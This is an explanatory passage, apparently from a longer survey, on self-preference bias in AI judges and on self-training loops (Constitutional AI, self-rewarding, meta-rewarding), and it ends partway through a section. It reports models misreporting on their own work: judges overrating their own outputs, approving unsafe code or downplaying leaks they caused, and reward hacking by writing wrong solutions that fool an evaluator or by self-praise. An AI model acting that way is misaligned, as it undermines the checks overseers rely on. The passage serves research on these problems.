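Familiarity helps explain why judges sometimes favour answers from their own model family. Related models learn from similar data, so one model's text is probably predictable to another. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that the style of the answers and the data used in a judge's later training can also influence the bias.

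The cause of this bias matters in the comparison stage of Constitutional AI, where the judge compares two answers by the same model. A bonus for recognised authorship applies to both answers and cancels out, but a preference for predictable text still favours the more predictable answer.

### Testing recognition against familiarity

Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations on nine open-weight judges in their rubric experiment. They asked each judge whether it had written each answer, then grouped its own answers by whether it said yes. They also compared each judge's own answers with other models' answers among the quarter of all answers that the judge found most predictable. The table shows their self-preference ratio, where 1 means equal treatment.

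| Benchmark | Own answers the judge recognised | Own answers it did not recognise | Most predictable quarter of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programs) | 1.88 (1.75–2.02) | 0.72 (0.67–0.78) | 1.48 (1.10–2.61) |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 1.01 (0.99–1.03) | 0.78 (0.67–0.94) | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 1.16 (1.06–1.29) | 1.09 (0.99–1.21) | 0.94 (0.89–1.03) |

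Judges were nearly twice as lenient towards failures in programs they claimed as their own, and stricter than usual towards failures in programs they said were not theirs. The difference was smaller for medical answers, where judges showed no extra leniency even towards answers they recognised as their own. For IFEval, the intervals overlap.

The programming result doesn't prove that judges are more lenient because they recognize their own programs. They may have labeled programs as their own because the programs looked correct. A judge that missed a bug might then both label the program as its own and mark it as passing the test.

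If familiarity explained self-preference, the ratio should drop to about 1 when the judge finds all the answers similarly predictable. It stayed at 1.48 for programs and was barely above 1 for medical answers, while on IFEval no excess remained. Pombal and colleagues consider the ratios for the other three quarters unreliable, because a judge's own answers rarely fall in them. The evidence against familiarity therefore comes mostly from the programs. But a quarter is a broad group, and the judge's own programs may have been the most predictable ones in it.

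For programs, length had a larger effect than either. Across all 12 judges, the ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs to 5.32 for the longest quarter. Pombal and colleagues attribute this to longer outputs being harder to evaluate. A long program may also contain more clues about who wrote it, or more places to repeat a mistake.

Changing the text tests this more directly than sorting it. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) replaced two words of an answer with synonyms. This made judges, especially the stronger models, worse at recognising their own answers. It also made them more accurate when their own answer was objectively the worse one (p < 0.01).

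Swapping in two synonyms hardly changes what an answer says, so this is good evidence that some of the bias depends on wording. It doesn't show whether recognition or familiarity is responsible, because an unexpected synonym also makes text less predictable. The gain may also have come from the swaps making the judge's answer read slightly worse. The judge would then reject it more often, which is always correct in these cases.

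### When the text sits in the model's own turn

In the experiments on summaries, chatbot answers and rubrics, the judge read the text inside a prompt. In practice, a model often checks its work in the same conversation where it produced it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations on the same text, so a preference for a certain style can't explain the difference in judgments.

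The study compared three arrangements. In the fresh-context arrangement, a user presents code or a proposed action and asks the model to rate it. In the previous-turn arrangement, the same text appears as the assistant's last message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn arrangement, the model writes the text and rates it within one response. The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. All of them showed self-attribution bias in at least some tasks, rating the same text as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn.

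The clearest measurements come from code written to fix real software problems, where tests show whether each fix works. The researchers summarise the ratings with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Where the code appears | AUROC | Correct and incorrect fixes ranked the wrong way round |
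|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | About 1 pair in 100 |
| Model's previous turn | 0.92 | About 8 pairs in 100 |
| Same turn as the rating | 0.89 | About 11 pairs in 100 |

AUROC fell because the ratings of incorrect fixes rose more than those of correct ones. If every rating had risen by one point, a developer could have raised the pass mark by one point and accepted the same fixes as before. Here, a higher pass mark would also reject some correct fixes.

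These figures come from GPT-5 rating its own code. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the same positions, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Other pairings of models gave similar results, and ratings were generally most inflated when the rater had written the text. The bias is therefore strongest on-policy, when a model judges output it has just produced.

Placing text in a model's own turn has a less predictable effect when the model didn't write it. When the researchers did this with essays, seven of the ten models judged them more harshly on average, including Gemma 3 27B, by 2.4 points out of 10. The other three became more lenient, Claude 3.5 Haiku the most, by 0.7 points. However, in a set of computer-use scenarios, some models underrated the risk of actions they hadn't chosen, so the bias doesn't always require the model to be the real author.

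The effect could be large in high-stakes cases. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe code change when the change appeared in its own turn. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Khullar and colleagues describe their datasets as simple and did not study long agent sessions, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown.

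Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating harmful code, and found that longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. This test covered one model and one task, so it doesn't show that reasoning never helps. The bias did weaken in some cases. The researchers think this may be because the extra text makes the exchange less like the one in which the model produced its answer.

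Nobody has established the mechanism. Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to commitment bias in people, who tend to defend a choice because they made it. They also suggest that training models to behave as coherent agents may make them less likely to contradict themselves. Tsui found that models correct a user's errors more readily than the same errors in their own replies, which is consistent with these explanations.

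Moving the text into a fresh context avoids this bias. But Pombal and colleagues' judges already read each answer in a new prompt, and several still judged their own failures more leniently. So position must be only one of the causes.

### The position of a constitutional critique

In the 2022 version of Constitutional AI, the model critiques a draft in the assistant's previous turn, which is where Khullar and colleagues found leniency. The model has also just written that draft, so the format combines the two conditions under which the bias was strongest. The model will probably overlook or play down some faults that it would report if a user showed it the same draft in a new conversation.

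This is an inference, because Khullar and colleagues tested ratings and approvals rather than written critiques. The wording of the request may reduce the effect. A neutral request for a risk score lets the model answer that there is no risk, while many of the 2022 instructions are written as if the draft is harmful and tell the model to identify the harm. But a model can comply by naming a trivial fault, so a critique may look thorough but omit the serious one.

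A weaker critique may also do little damage when the model revises the answer anyway, since Bai and colleagues found that large models revised almost as well without a critique. The bias should matter more when the model's verdict decides whether an answer gets revised, because a lenient verdict leaves the draft unchanged. Such a verdict is also much closer to the approvals in the experiment.

The comparison stage should largely escape the problem, because neither answer stands in the feedback model's own earlier turn.

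### Does it matter if the judge is told who wrote the text?

Position may matter because it marks the text as the judge's own, and Khullar and colleagues tested whether simply stating who wrote the text has the same effect. They gave each model insecure code in a fresh context and told it that it had written the code, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Khullar and colleagues conclude that saying who wrote the code doesn't by itself produce self-attribution bias.

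*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim et al., August 2026) seems to disagree. Its experiment was designed to remove writing style, so that a judge could favour its own choices but not its own wording. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 sets of story ingredients, choosing 20 sentences for each set from the same list of 200 ready-made ones. The models then rated the sets from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

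Without labels, self-preference disappeared on average once the researchers had controlled for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges. Among the eight judges that made real use of the scale, the remaining bonus was 0.003 points. (Including two judges that gave nearly every set one of two adjacent scores raised it to 0.18, but a model that let the bias vary between judges found no significant average bonus even with all ten.)

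Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model should have found its own characteristic choices familiar, but the evidence is weak.

Perplexity depends on wording, and here every judge read the same ready-made sentences, no matter who had chosen them. Whether self-preference comes from recognition or familiarity, we would expect no bias when the wording doesn't differ.

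In the second part, the researchers paired sets that a judge had rated almost equally, one selected by the judge itself and one by another model. They then showed the judge each set twice, labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher with the first label. Neither who had actually made the selection nor whether the label was true made a significant difference.

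All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six judges raised the "own" scores and lowered the "other" scores. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised the "own" scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered the "other" scores. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but it lowered the "other" scores more.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since both found that labels move scores only modestly. Chae and colleagues report an average shift in one direction of 0.43 points, about 7 percent of the range from 1 to 7. Khullar and colleagues report a typical spread between labels of half a point, or 5 percent of the range from 0 to 10. These are different measures, so the comparison is rough. Khullar and colleagues asked whether labels could explain the large shifts they saw when text stood in the model's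 own turn, and half a point is too small to do so. Chae and colleagues were looking for any consistent effect, and had enough ratings (4,800) to find a small one.

The tasks also differ. Insecure code contains a flaw that the judge can point to regardless of the label. The originality of a set of story ingredients has no correct score, so a label can influence the score more. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by only 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10 and lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. They didn't test tasks with verifiable answers, so their result doesn't contradict the one on code.

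Labels can matter more when a judge chooses between two similar texts. In Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's preference for its own one-sentence summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with the labels swapped. On the longer CNN summaries, it fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's preference hardly changed on either type of summary. Those labels gave the source of each summary, so the models' reputations may have influenced the results. Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by not naming any models.

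A label is therefore most likely to change a constitutional judge's verdict when the principle concerns tone or helpfulness, or when two answers comply about equally well. It should matter much less when the principle has a plain factual test, such as whether a reply names a tool for breaking into a neighbour's wifi.

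## What happens when a model is trained on its own judgements?

In constitutional training, a model's verdicts shape the next model's training data, so a fault the critic misses can recur in later rounds. Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts, 300 of which break a principle. A critic checks every draft, and the model repairs each violation the critic reports. If the critic misses 20 percent of violations, 60 enter the training data, but if it misses 30 percent because it is judging its own text, 90 do.

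The next round starts with a model trained on that data. If this model breaks the principle as often as its training examples do, its violation rate has dropped from 30 percent to 6 or 9 percent. The results of later rounds depend on which violations the critic misses.

If it misses them at random, each round removes most of what remains, and leniency only slows the progress. If it has a blind spot, it misses the same kind of violation every time, and once only that kind remains, further rounds repair nothing. Things get worse if a judge picks the better of two answers and finds the faulty one more attractive, perhaps because a false claim makes the answer sound more confident. If a share v of answers has the fault and the judge prefers a faulty answer whenever a pair contains one, the share among the winners is

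1 − (1 − v)²

The table follows all three cases. In the last one, the judge starts choosing between pairs in the second round.

| Violations the critic misses | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 20% | 6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| A random 30% | 9% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| The same 20% every time | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| The same 30% every time | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| The same 20%, which the judge also prefers | 6% | 11.6% | 21.9% |
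| The same 30%, which the judge also prefers | 9% | 17.2% | 31.4% |

These numbers are invented, and real judges are less consistent than this. Whether the critic's misses are random matters more here than whether it misses 20 or 30 percent.

### Ten rounds of self-refinement

Some of this can happen without training. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2, refine their own answers over several rounds. In each round, a model criticised its answer, rewrote it, and kept the rewrite only if it gave the rewrite a higher score. The main task was translation into English from Yoruba and three other languages with relatively little training text. Scores ran from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25, with one point off for a minor error and five for a major one.

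Xu and colleagues use two statistics for what they call self-bias. The first is the average amount by which the model overrates its answers:

bias = average of (model's own score − true score)

For the true score they mostly used BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference translation. A bias of zero can hide a lopsided judge, though. A model that marks nine translations one point too low and a tenth nine points too high has no bias on average. So the second statistic, distance skewness, measures whether the errors are symmetrical around zero. If x is the model's error on each answer, then

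skewness = 1 − (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ|) / (sum of |xᵢ + xⱼ|)

where both sums run over all pairs of answers. It is 0 if overestimates and underestimates mirror each other, and 1 if the model is always wrong by the same amount in the same direction. The lopsided judge above scores 0.44.

The next table gives both statistics for Yoruba, with a human annotator's scores as the true ones.

| Model | Bias at the start | Bias after ten rounds | Skewness at the start | Skewness after ten rounds |
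|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The models scored their translations higher than before, although the translations had not measurably improved. GPT-3.5's bias grew least, but it was already close to the maximum of 25. The human scores come from one graduate student who rated a small sample, but the BLEURT scores showed a similar pattern.

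One Yoruba sentence describes mice that are no longer diabetic. GPT-4 translated it as healthy rats that had become diabetic, and both GPT-4 and the annotator scored the translation at −11. After two rewrites, the rats still had diabetes and the annotator's score was still −11, but GPT-4 gave its reworded translation a perfect 0. Across the test, another automatic metric showed the translations becoming more fluent and easier to understand, which may be what the models were rewarding.

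Refinement helped more when the fault was easy to see. In a second task, the models had to write a text that included about 30 given words. GPT-3.5 used all of them in about 2 percent of its first attempts and in about 20 percent by the fifth round. Progress then stalled for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and both models overestimated their success by a wide margin.

### How much of the growth is self-preference?

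Any inaccurate judge would produce some growth in bias. Even if a judge's errors average out to zero, when it keeps the highest-scoring of many answers, it will tend to keep one that it has overrated. The more answers it chooses from, the larger the error in the winner's score.

Xu and colleagues found this pattern when they imitated the selection step of self-training. Llama 2 7B had a bias of 8.8 points when it wrote a single translation, and 20.9 points when it wrote 32 and chose the one it scored highest. They describe this as an amplification of self-bias, but they didn't test an external judge with equally noisy scores, which would also have shown some increase.

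Some evidence suggests that the models' own style mattered. GPT-4 and Gemini scored translations by a separate translation system more harshly than BLEURT did. Xu and colleagues then had each model paraphrase those translations, and the bias rose for all three models tested. They attribute this mainly to the paraphrases being worse translations, which the models mistook for improvements.

Bias grew less in larger models. It levelled off after the fifth round in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 but kept rising in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. Outside feedback helped more clearly, as translation quality rose consistently for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini when they received error reports from a separate model, InstructScore. In the mouse example, GPT-4 corrected the reversed statement about diabetes on its first rewrite, and the annotator's score went from −11 to −2 and then −1.

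However, InstructScore could see the reference translation, which is why Xu and colleagues call it an oracle. The experiment shows that a model can use accurate criticism, but not that an external judge would supply it without seeing the reference.

### Self-rewarding: the model as its own teacher

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on its own judgements. They started with Llama 2 70B and taught it to follow instructions and score answers, using a few thousand examples from a human-written dataset. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of 5 three times. The best and worst answers formed a training pair. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, without a separate preference model. The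 improved model wrote and judged the next batch of answers.

| | After the human examples | After one self-judged round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of an answer | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

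The gains in the first row are at least partly real, because three members of the research team, judging blind, also found that the later models had a growing advantage over a baseline. The models could improve despite self-preference because both answers in each training pair came from the same model, so any bonus for authorship cancelled out, as it does in the comparison stage of Constitutional AI.

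A bias towards long answers doesn't cancel out when a model is trained on its own judgements. The model's answers more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues accept that this may have contributed to the higher win rates. The model got no better at mathematics, and they infer that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, which fits the sharpening account of self-improvement.

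The improvement in judging doesn't show whether the model became more lenient towards its own text, because the researchers measured it on answers written by people. Even on those answers, when the final model gave a perfect 5, people had ranked the answer first only 43 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for an answer picked at random.

Yuan and colleagues expected the effect to level off in realistic settings. They ran only a few rounds of training in one setting, did not study whether the model could learn to exploit its own judge, and did no safety evaluation. Because a constitution is largely about safety, their results were early evidence for self-training in general, but not for constitutional self-training.

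### Training the judge as well

Researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University continued this work in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They suspected that self-rewarding levels off because it trains the model to answer but not to judge. So they added a third role, the "meta-judge", in which the model compares two of its own judgements of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. Training on these choices was meant to improve the model's judging. To control length, they also chose the shortest of the answers with similarly high scores.

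"Meta-Rewarding Language Models" started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is much smaller than the Llama 2 70B used in "Self-Rewarding Language Models". It ran four rounds of training, with and without a meta-judge step in which the model also judges its own judgements. GPT-4 judged the resulting models on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, which has harder instructions.

| Round | AlpacaEval, self-rewarding | AlpacaEval, with meta-judge | Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | Arena-Hard, with meta-judge |
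|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

Plain self-rewarding gained almost nothing on AlpacaEval in its fourth round. Its Arena-Hard score fell slightly, but the drop was well within the margin of error of about two points either way, so "levelled off" describes the result better than "declined". The version with a meta-judge was still improving when the experiment ended.

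Training also made the judge more generous, which matters if it is applying a constitution. The judge scored the same set of answers from the original model before and after two rounds of judge training, and its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The cause seems to be the model's own choices as meta-judge. It chose the judgement with the higher score 63 percent of the time in the first round and 98 percent in the second, so in effect the training rewarded generous marking as if it were accurate.

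This leniency did little immediate harm because DPO only uses the order of the scores. If every answer gains half a point, the same answer still wins. Leniency becomes a problem when so many answers score close to 5 that the judge can't separate them, and the researchers report that this did happen to some degree. Even a uniform rise in scores matters when a constitutional critic decides whether an answer passes. If the pass mark is 4.5, a rise in the average from 4.1 to 4.7 could let through a large share of the answers it used to reject.

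By the end of training, the judge agreed with GPT-4 on 57 percent of a set of answer pairs, compared with 56 percent for the original model and 50 percent for chance. When each pair consisted of the answers the judge itself had rated best and worst out of seven, agreement rose from 56 to 64 percent. Self-training can therefore make progress with a fairly poor judge, if the judge only has to tell very good answers from very bad ones.

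The researchers also tried one round with an external judge, the 34-billion-parameter reward model Starling. The win rate was 24.6 percent, below both the self-judged version and the starting point. They suspect Starling favoured long answers.

### A frozen judge or a moving one?

In these loops the judge changes whenever the generator does. A developer could instead freeze a copy of the original model and use it as the judge throughout. A frozen self-judge can't drift towards giving every output full marks, but it also can't improve through training, and the generator can learn to exploit its weaknesses for as long as training continues.

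*What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026) compared a frozen judge with a moving one, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The judge writes down what an answer lacks, and a separate program scores the answer by how similar it is in meaning to that criticism, on the idea that a complete answer already contains whatever the judge asks for. The trained model beat the original on 52.0 percent of 1,000 prompts with the frozen judge, 51.3 percent with the moving judge, and 49.9 percent with a judge that chose at random.

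None of this was statistically significant. With 1,000 prompts, chance alone commonly moves a win rate by 1.6 points in either direction, so the experiment doesn't show that one judge is better than the other, or that either improved the model. Stranges and Yang hypothesize that a moving judge makes training less stable because the target keeps shifting. This is plausible, and the marking drift in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* is consistent with it.

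### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

The more serious worry is reward hacking, where a model learns to get a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Yuan and colleagues left open whether self-judging could lead to this, and later work found that it can.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model solved reasoning problems, then answered questions about its own solutions and earned a reward for answering "Yes". Accuracy improved a lot at first. When training continued long after accuracy had stopped improving, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write incorrect solutions that drew a "Yes". Its reasoning became formulaic and unconnected to the problems.

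Stopping training early would have avoided the collapse, but only someone with the correct answers would have known when to stop, because the collapse could not be predicted from the reward.

Giving the evaluator the correct answer on 10 percent of prompts prevented the collapse, and so did giving it on only 1 percent. The 1 percent result is surprising because a trick that fools the evaluator on the other 99 percent of prompts should still earn a high reward. Perhaps the occasional check stops the model from discovering the trick. If so, the protection might fail in a longer training run or with a model that finds the trick sooner.

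Some self-rewards fail even when the model doesn't deceive a judge. In majority voting, a model answers a question many times and earns a reward for giving its most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this training drives the probability of that answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. If a model gives a certain wrong answer 40 percent of the time and the right one 35 percent of the time, its accuracy on that question falls from 35 percent to zero. The sharpening account implies the same risk when the reward is the log-probability of the model's own answer, as in the training procedure in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026).

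### The stock phrases of 2022

Anthropic's original experiments with Constitutional AI had a milder case of the same problem. When the researchers trained the model for too long, it began reassuring users in response to most red-team prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it correctly rejected the idea but then told the user, who had expressed no self-doubt, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Other answers became too harsh.

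Some arithmetic shows how a slight preference can turn into a stock phrase. Preference models usually treat a difference in score, d, as a probability, so that a label of p for the better answer corresponds to

d = log( p / (1 − p) )

Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model then makes the better answer more common, relative to the other, by a factor of

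exp(d/β) = ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

Suppose 1 percent of answers contain a reassuring phrase, and the judge slightly prefers those answers. With β = 0.2, the factor is the odds raised to the fifth power.

| Label for the answer with the phrase | Factor | Share of answers with the phrase after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.6 | 7% |
| 0.8 | 1,024 | 91% |
| 0.99 | 9.5 billion | Almost 100% |

The value of β is made up, and real training stops before it reaches this ideal solution. Still, the pattern fits the results in *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback*, which clamped the labels from judges that reasoned step by step. Clamping them to between 0.2 and 0.8 helped slightly, and 0.4 to 0.6 helped more. The drawback is that a flagrant violation then counts for no more than a slight flaw. A reply that explains how to break into a neighbour's wifi loses to a polite refusal by 0.6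 to 0.4, and an answer without the phrase might lose to one with it by the same margin.

The researchers also changed the judge's instructions in two ways, while keeping the same judge. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, and they drew on 16 principles instead of one when labelling, which made the preference model more robust.

### Is self-judging to blame?

Self-judgement probably didn't cause the stock phrases, since the judge was usually a separate pretrained model. The evasive assistants that Anthropic had trained on human labels also had a stock phrase, a flat refusal to answer. Reinforcement learning exaggerated the weaknesses of both human and model judges, though those weaknesses differed.

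External models can cause a collapse too. In on-policy distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's scores for text the student has just written. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a case where the teacher happened to score a few of the student's pathological early answers highly, and training then made such answers common. The student recovered when the researchers left these answers out of training, and a student that started with cleaner answers avoided the collapse. Self-preference can't explain the collapse, because the teacher and student were different models.

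*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports another way a model can exploit a judge, which works even when the judge is a different model. Its model learns to predict what a computer environment will return after an action, and a judge model scores the predictions. The model can raise its score by inserting praise for its own prediction into the text, without improving the prediction.

An imperfect reward is enough to produce reward hacking, and self-judging has two features that could make it worse. First, the judge's errors overlap with the generator's, so the generator already makes the mistakes that the judge misses. An external judge also misses some mistakes, but the generator has to find them by trial and error. Second, a judge that learns along with the generator can become more lenient over time. Freezing the judge prevents this drift but doesn't remove the overlap in errors.

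None of these studies has measured the difference directly. That would require two training runs that differ only in the judge, one using the model itself and the other an equally accurate external judge, with both continued until they fail.

Changing the judge also can't fix flawed written criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of strong judges from several model families to distinguish judging errors from flawed criteria. If the training judge passes an answer on a criterion and the panel fails it, the judge was wrong. If the panel agrees that the answer meets the rubric but rates it worse overall when judging without the rubric, the rubric is incomplete. A model trained on a principle that doesn't cover needless reassurance could satisfy every judge and still tell users they are valued when they don't need to hear it.

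### Tying the judge to checkable facts

The 1 percent experiment suggests keeping the self-judge but checking it against something it can't influence. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) does this by training the judge. A single model criticises each step while solving a problem. It gets one reward if its final answer is correct and another if its verdict on that answer is accurate, so it gets less reward when it calls a wrong answer right.

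Rewarding a model for correct verdicts on its own answers gives it less incentive to judge carefully when most of those answers are right. If the model answers correctly 60 percent of the time, a critic that passes every answer is right 60 percent of the time, and more careful judging could raise its reward substantially. If the model answers correctly 95 percent of the time, passing every answer already gets 95 percent of the possible reward. A developer could correct for this by rewarding the critic more for catching errors, or by training it on a balanced mix of right and wrong answers.

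*Qwen-AgentWorld* leaves the judge unchanged and uses a rule-based program to compute part of the reward. The model gets no reward for praising its own output when the program can check the prediction.

Both methods need tasks with checkable answers, which most constitutional principles don't provide. A developer can still train the critic to report its own errors accurately in mathematics and hope that this carries over to questions of harm or tone, but none of these experiments tested whether it does.

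The Chinese company DeepSeek has used self-judging at a much larger scale. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), its researchers used external tools when these could verify an answer, as in some coding and mathematics tasks. For more general tasks, they used what they call the constitutional AI approach, in which DeepSeek-V3's own votes on answers served as feedback. They say this significantly improved the model's performance in subjective evaluations, but their account of the method includes no figures or comparison with an external judge.

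Voting makes a judge more consistent, which helps if its errors are random. If a judge is right 70 percent of the time on one kind of question, the majority of five independent votes would be right about 84 percent of the time. But if it is right only 30 percent of the time because it misunderstands the principle, the majority would be right about 16 percent of the time. Under DeepSeek's division of labour, the model also judges itself on exactly the questions where no tool can catch its mistakes.

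## Does a stronger external judge give better results?

If a model overlooks its own mistakes, a developer can have a stronger model do the judging. A small model might answer the red-team prompts while GPT-5 decides which answers break the constitution. Because the judge is a different model, it can't favor its own text, and it perhaps shares fewer of the small model's blind spots. It is also more capable, so it should know more and apply a principle more accurately. If training then goes better, either change could be the reason. More capable judges usually cost more, so if most of the benefit came from using a different model, a developer could save money by using a cheaper one.

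If the new judge also writes the revisions, a third change is that the generator trains on a better model's answers and can gain knowledge from them even if the judging was poor.

### Telling "external" from "stronger"

Four judges would separate the first two changes. Two come from the generator's model family and two from another family. In each pair, one judge is about as capable as the generator and the other is stronger. The generator, the prompts, the principles and the author of the revisions stay the same throughout. (The generator itself is the extreme case of an equally capable judge from its own family.)

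An invented example shows what each change could contribute. Suppose the generator gets 300 of 1,000 factual questions wrong, and a judge catches an error only if it would have answered the question correctly. Two stronger judges, a sibling of the generator and a model from another family, would each get 150 of the same questions wrong. The sibling makes only errors that the generator also makes, while the other judge's errors are unrelated to the generator's.

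| Errors the judge misses | Equally capable judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | 300 | 150 |
| Another family | 90 | 45 |

The equally capable outsider doesn't know the answer to 30 percent of all questions, so it misses 30 percent of the generator's 300 errors. In this example, switching to a judge from another family helps more than halving the judge's error rate. But if the two families made the same errors, the bottom row would match the top one. Real models fall between these two cases, so only an experiment can show how much an outsider adds.

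None of the training experiments below covers all four cells with judges that apply a constitution. Several cover two or three cells on other tasks.

### A judge the size of the generator

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) trained PaLM 2 Extra-Small to summarise Reddit posts, and tested two judges for comparing the summaries. People preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 71 percent of the time when the judge was the much bigger PaLM 2 Large, and 68 percent of the time when it was another version of Extra-Small. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

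The two judges differed far more in accuracy. Large agreed with human preferences 78.0 percent of the time and Extra-Small only 62.7 percent. A 15-point drop in accuracy can cost so little because training pools thousands of labels. As a rough model, count a correct label as +1 and a wrong one as −1. A judge that is right a fraction a of the time has an average vote of m = 2a − 1, and the number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to

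(1 − m²) / m²

This is about 2.2 for Large and 14.5 for Extra-Small, so the small judge needs six to seven times as many labels. That could still be cheap if the judge's errors are random.

How the researchers used the judge mattered at least as much as its size. In a second method, they skipped the reward model and had Extra-Small score each summary directly during reinforcement learning. People preferred these summaries to the starting model's 74 percent of the time. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting model were the same checkpoint, and the trained model won 66 percent of comparisons, compared with 63 percent for the earlier method with a reward model and the large judge.

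People did the final judging, so self-preference can't have inflated these results. They are good evidence that a self-judge can improve a model on fairly simple tasks such as summaries and helpful chat, where a wrong label seldom does much harm.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, similarly had a judge label fresh answers during training. They found that this beat RLHF in human evaluations on several tasks. They could also steer the feedback by changing the judge's instructions, which is how a constitution works. For models that read images, *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) compares LLaVA judges with 7 and 34 billion parameters. Even the smaller judge could improve the model, but the larger one seemed to give more consistent gains across benchmarks.

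### When the stronger model also supplies the answers

Many early open models improved a lot when GPT-4 judged their answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that the judging contributed little to this improvement.

Sharma and colleagues point out that the usual method used a weaker model as the teacher than as the judge. Developers first trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then used the stronger GPT-4 as the judge. When Sharma and colleagues repeated this with base models including Llama, Mistral and Yi, the judging stage raised win rates by more than 10 points in some cases, although Llama 7B gained much less. Models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers, with no judging stage, did as well as or better than the models trained in both stages. When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, the judging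 stage added little or nothing, and the same was true when Claude filled both roles.

A small simulation suggests why. In it, the teacher's answers typically rank around the 80th percentile of 100 possible answers, and the student's around the 40th. A judge can only choose among the student's own answers, so even perfect labels leave the student well below the teacher. Imitating the teacher gives the student good answers to learn from immediately.

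The comparison between imitation and feedback is less reliable than it looks, because the model that judged during training also judged the finished models in the final evaluation, with the same instructions. Sharma and colleagues point out that this should favour models trained on the judge's preferences. But it could also favour models trained by imitation, because their text resembles the judge's own and judges often prefer familiar text.

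The result still affects how to test constitutional critique. Suppose GPT-5 critiques and rewrites a small model's drafts, and the small model improves after training on the rewrites. Much of the gain may come from GPT-5's writing rather than its judgment. To test judgment alone, the small model would write its own revisions and GPT-5 would only score them. Even a written critique from GPT-5 would confound the test, because it can contain the right answer.

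### Changing only the judge, with a rubric

More recent experiments do keep the generator fixed. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on medical and academic questions, with a rubric for each question. The self-judge was a frozen copy of the starting model. Their method spreads each verdict over the words that most influenced it, which gives the generator more detailed feedback than a single score. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model graded the final answers. The averages in the last column weight the four tests equally.

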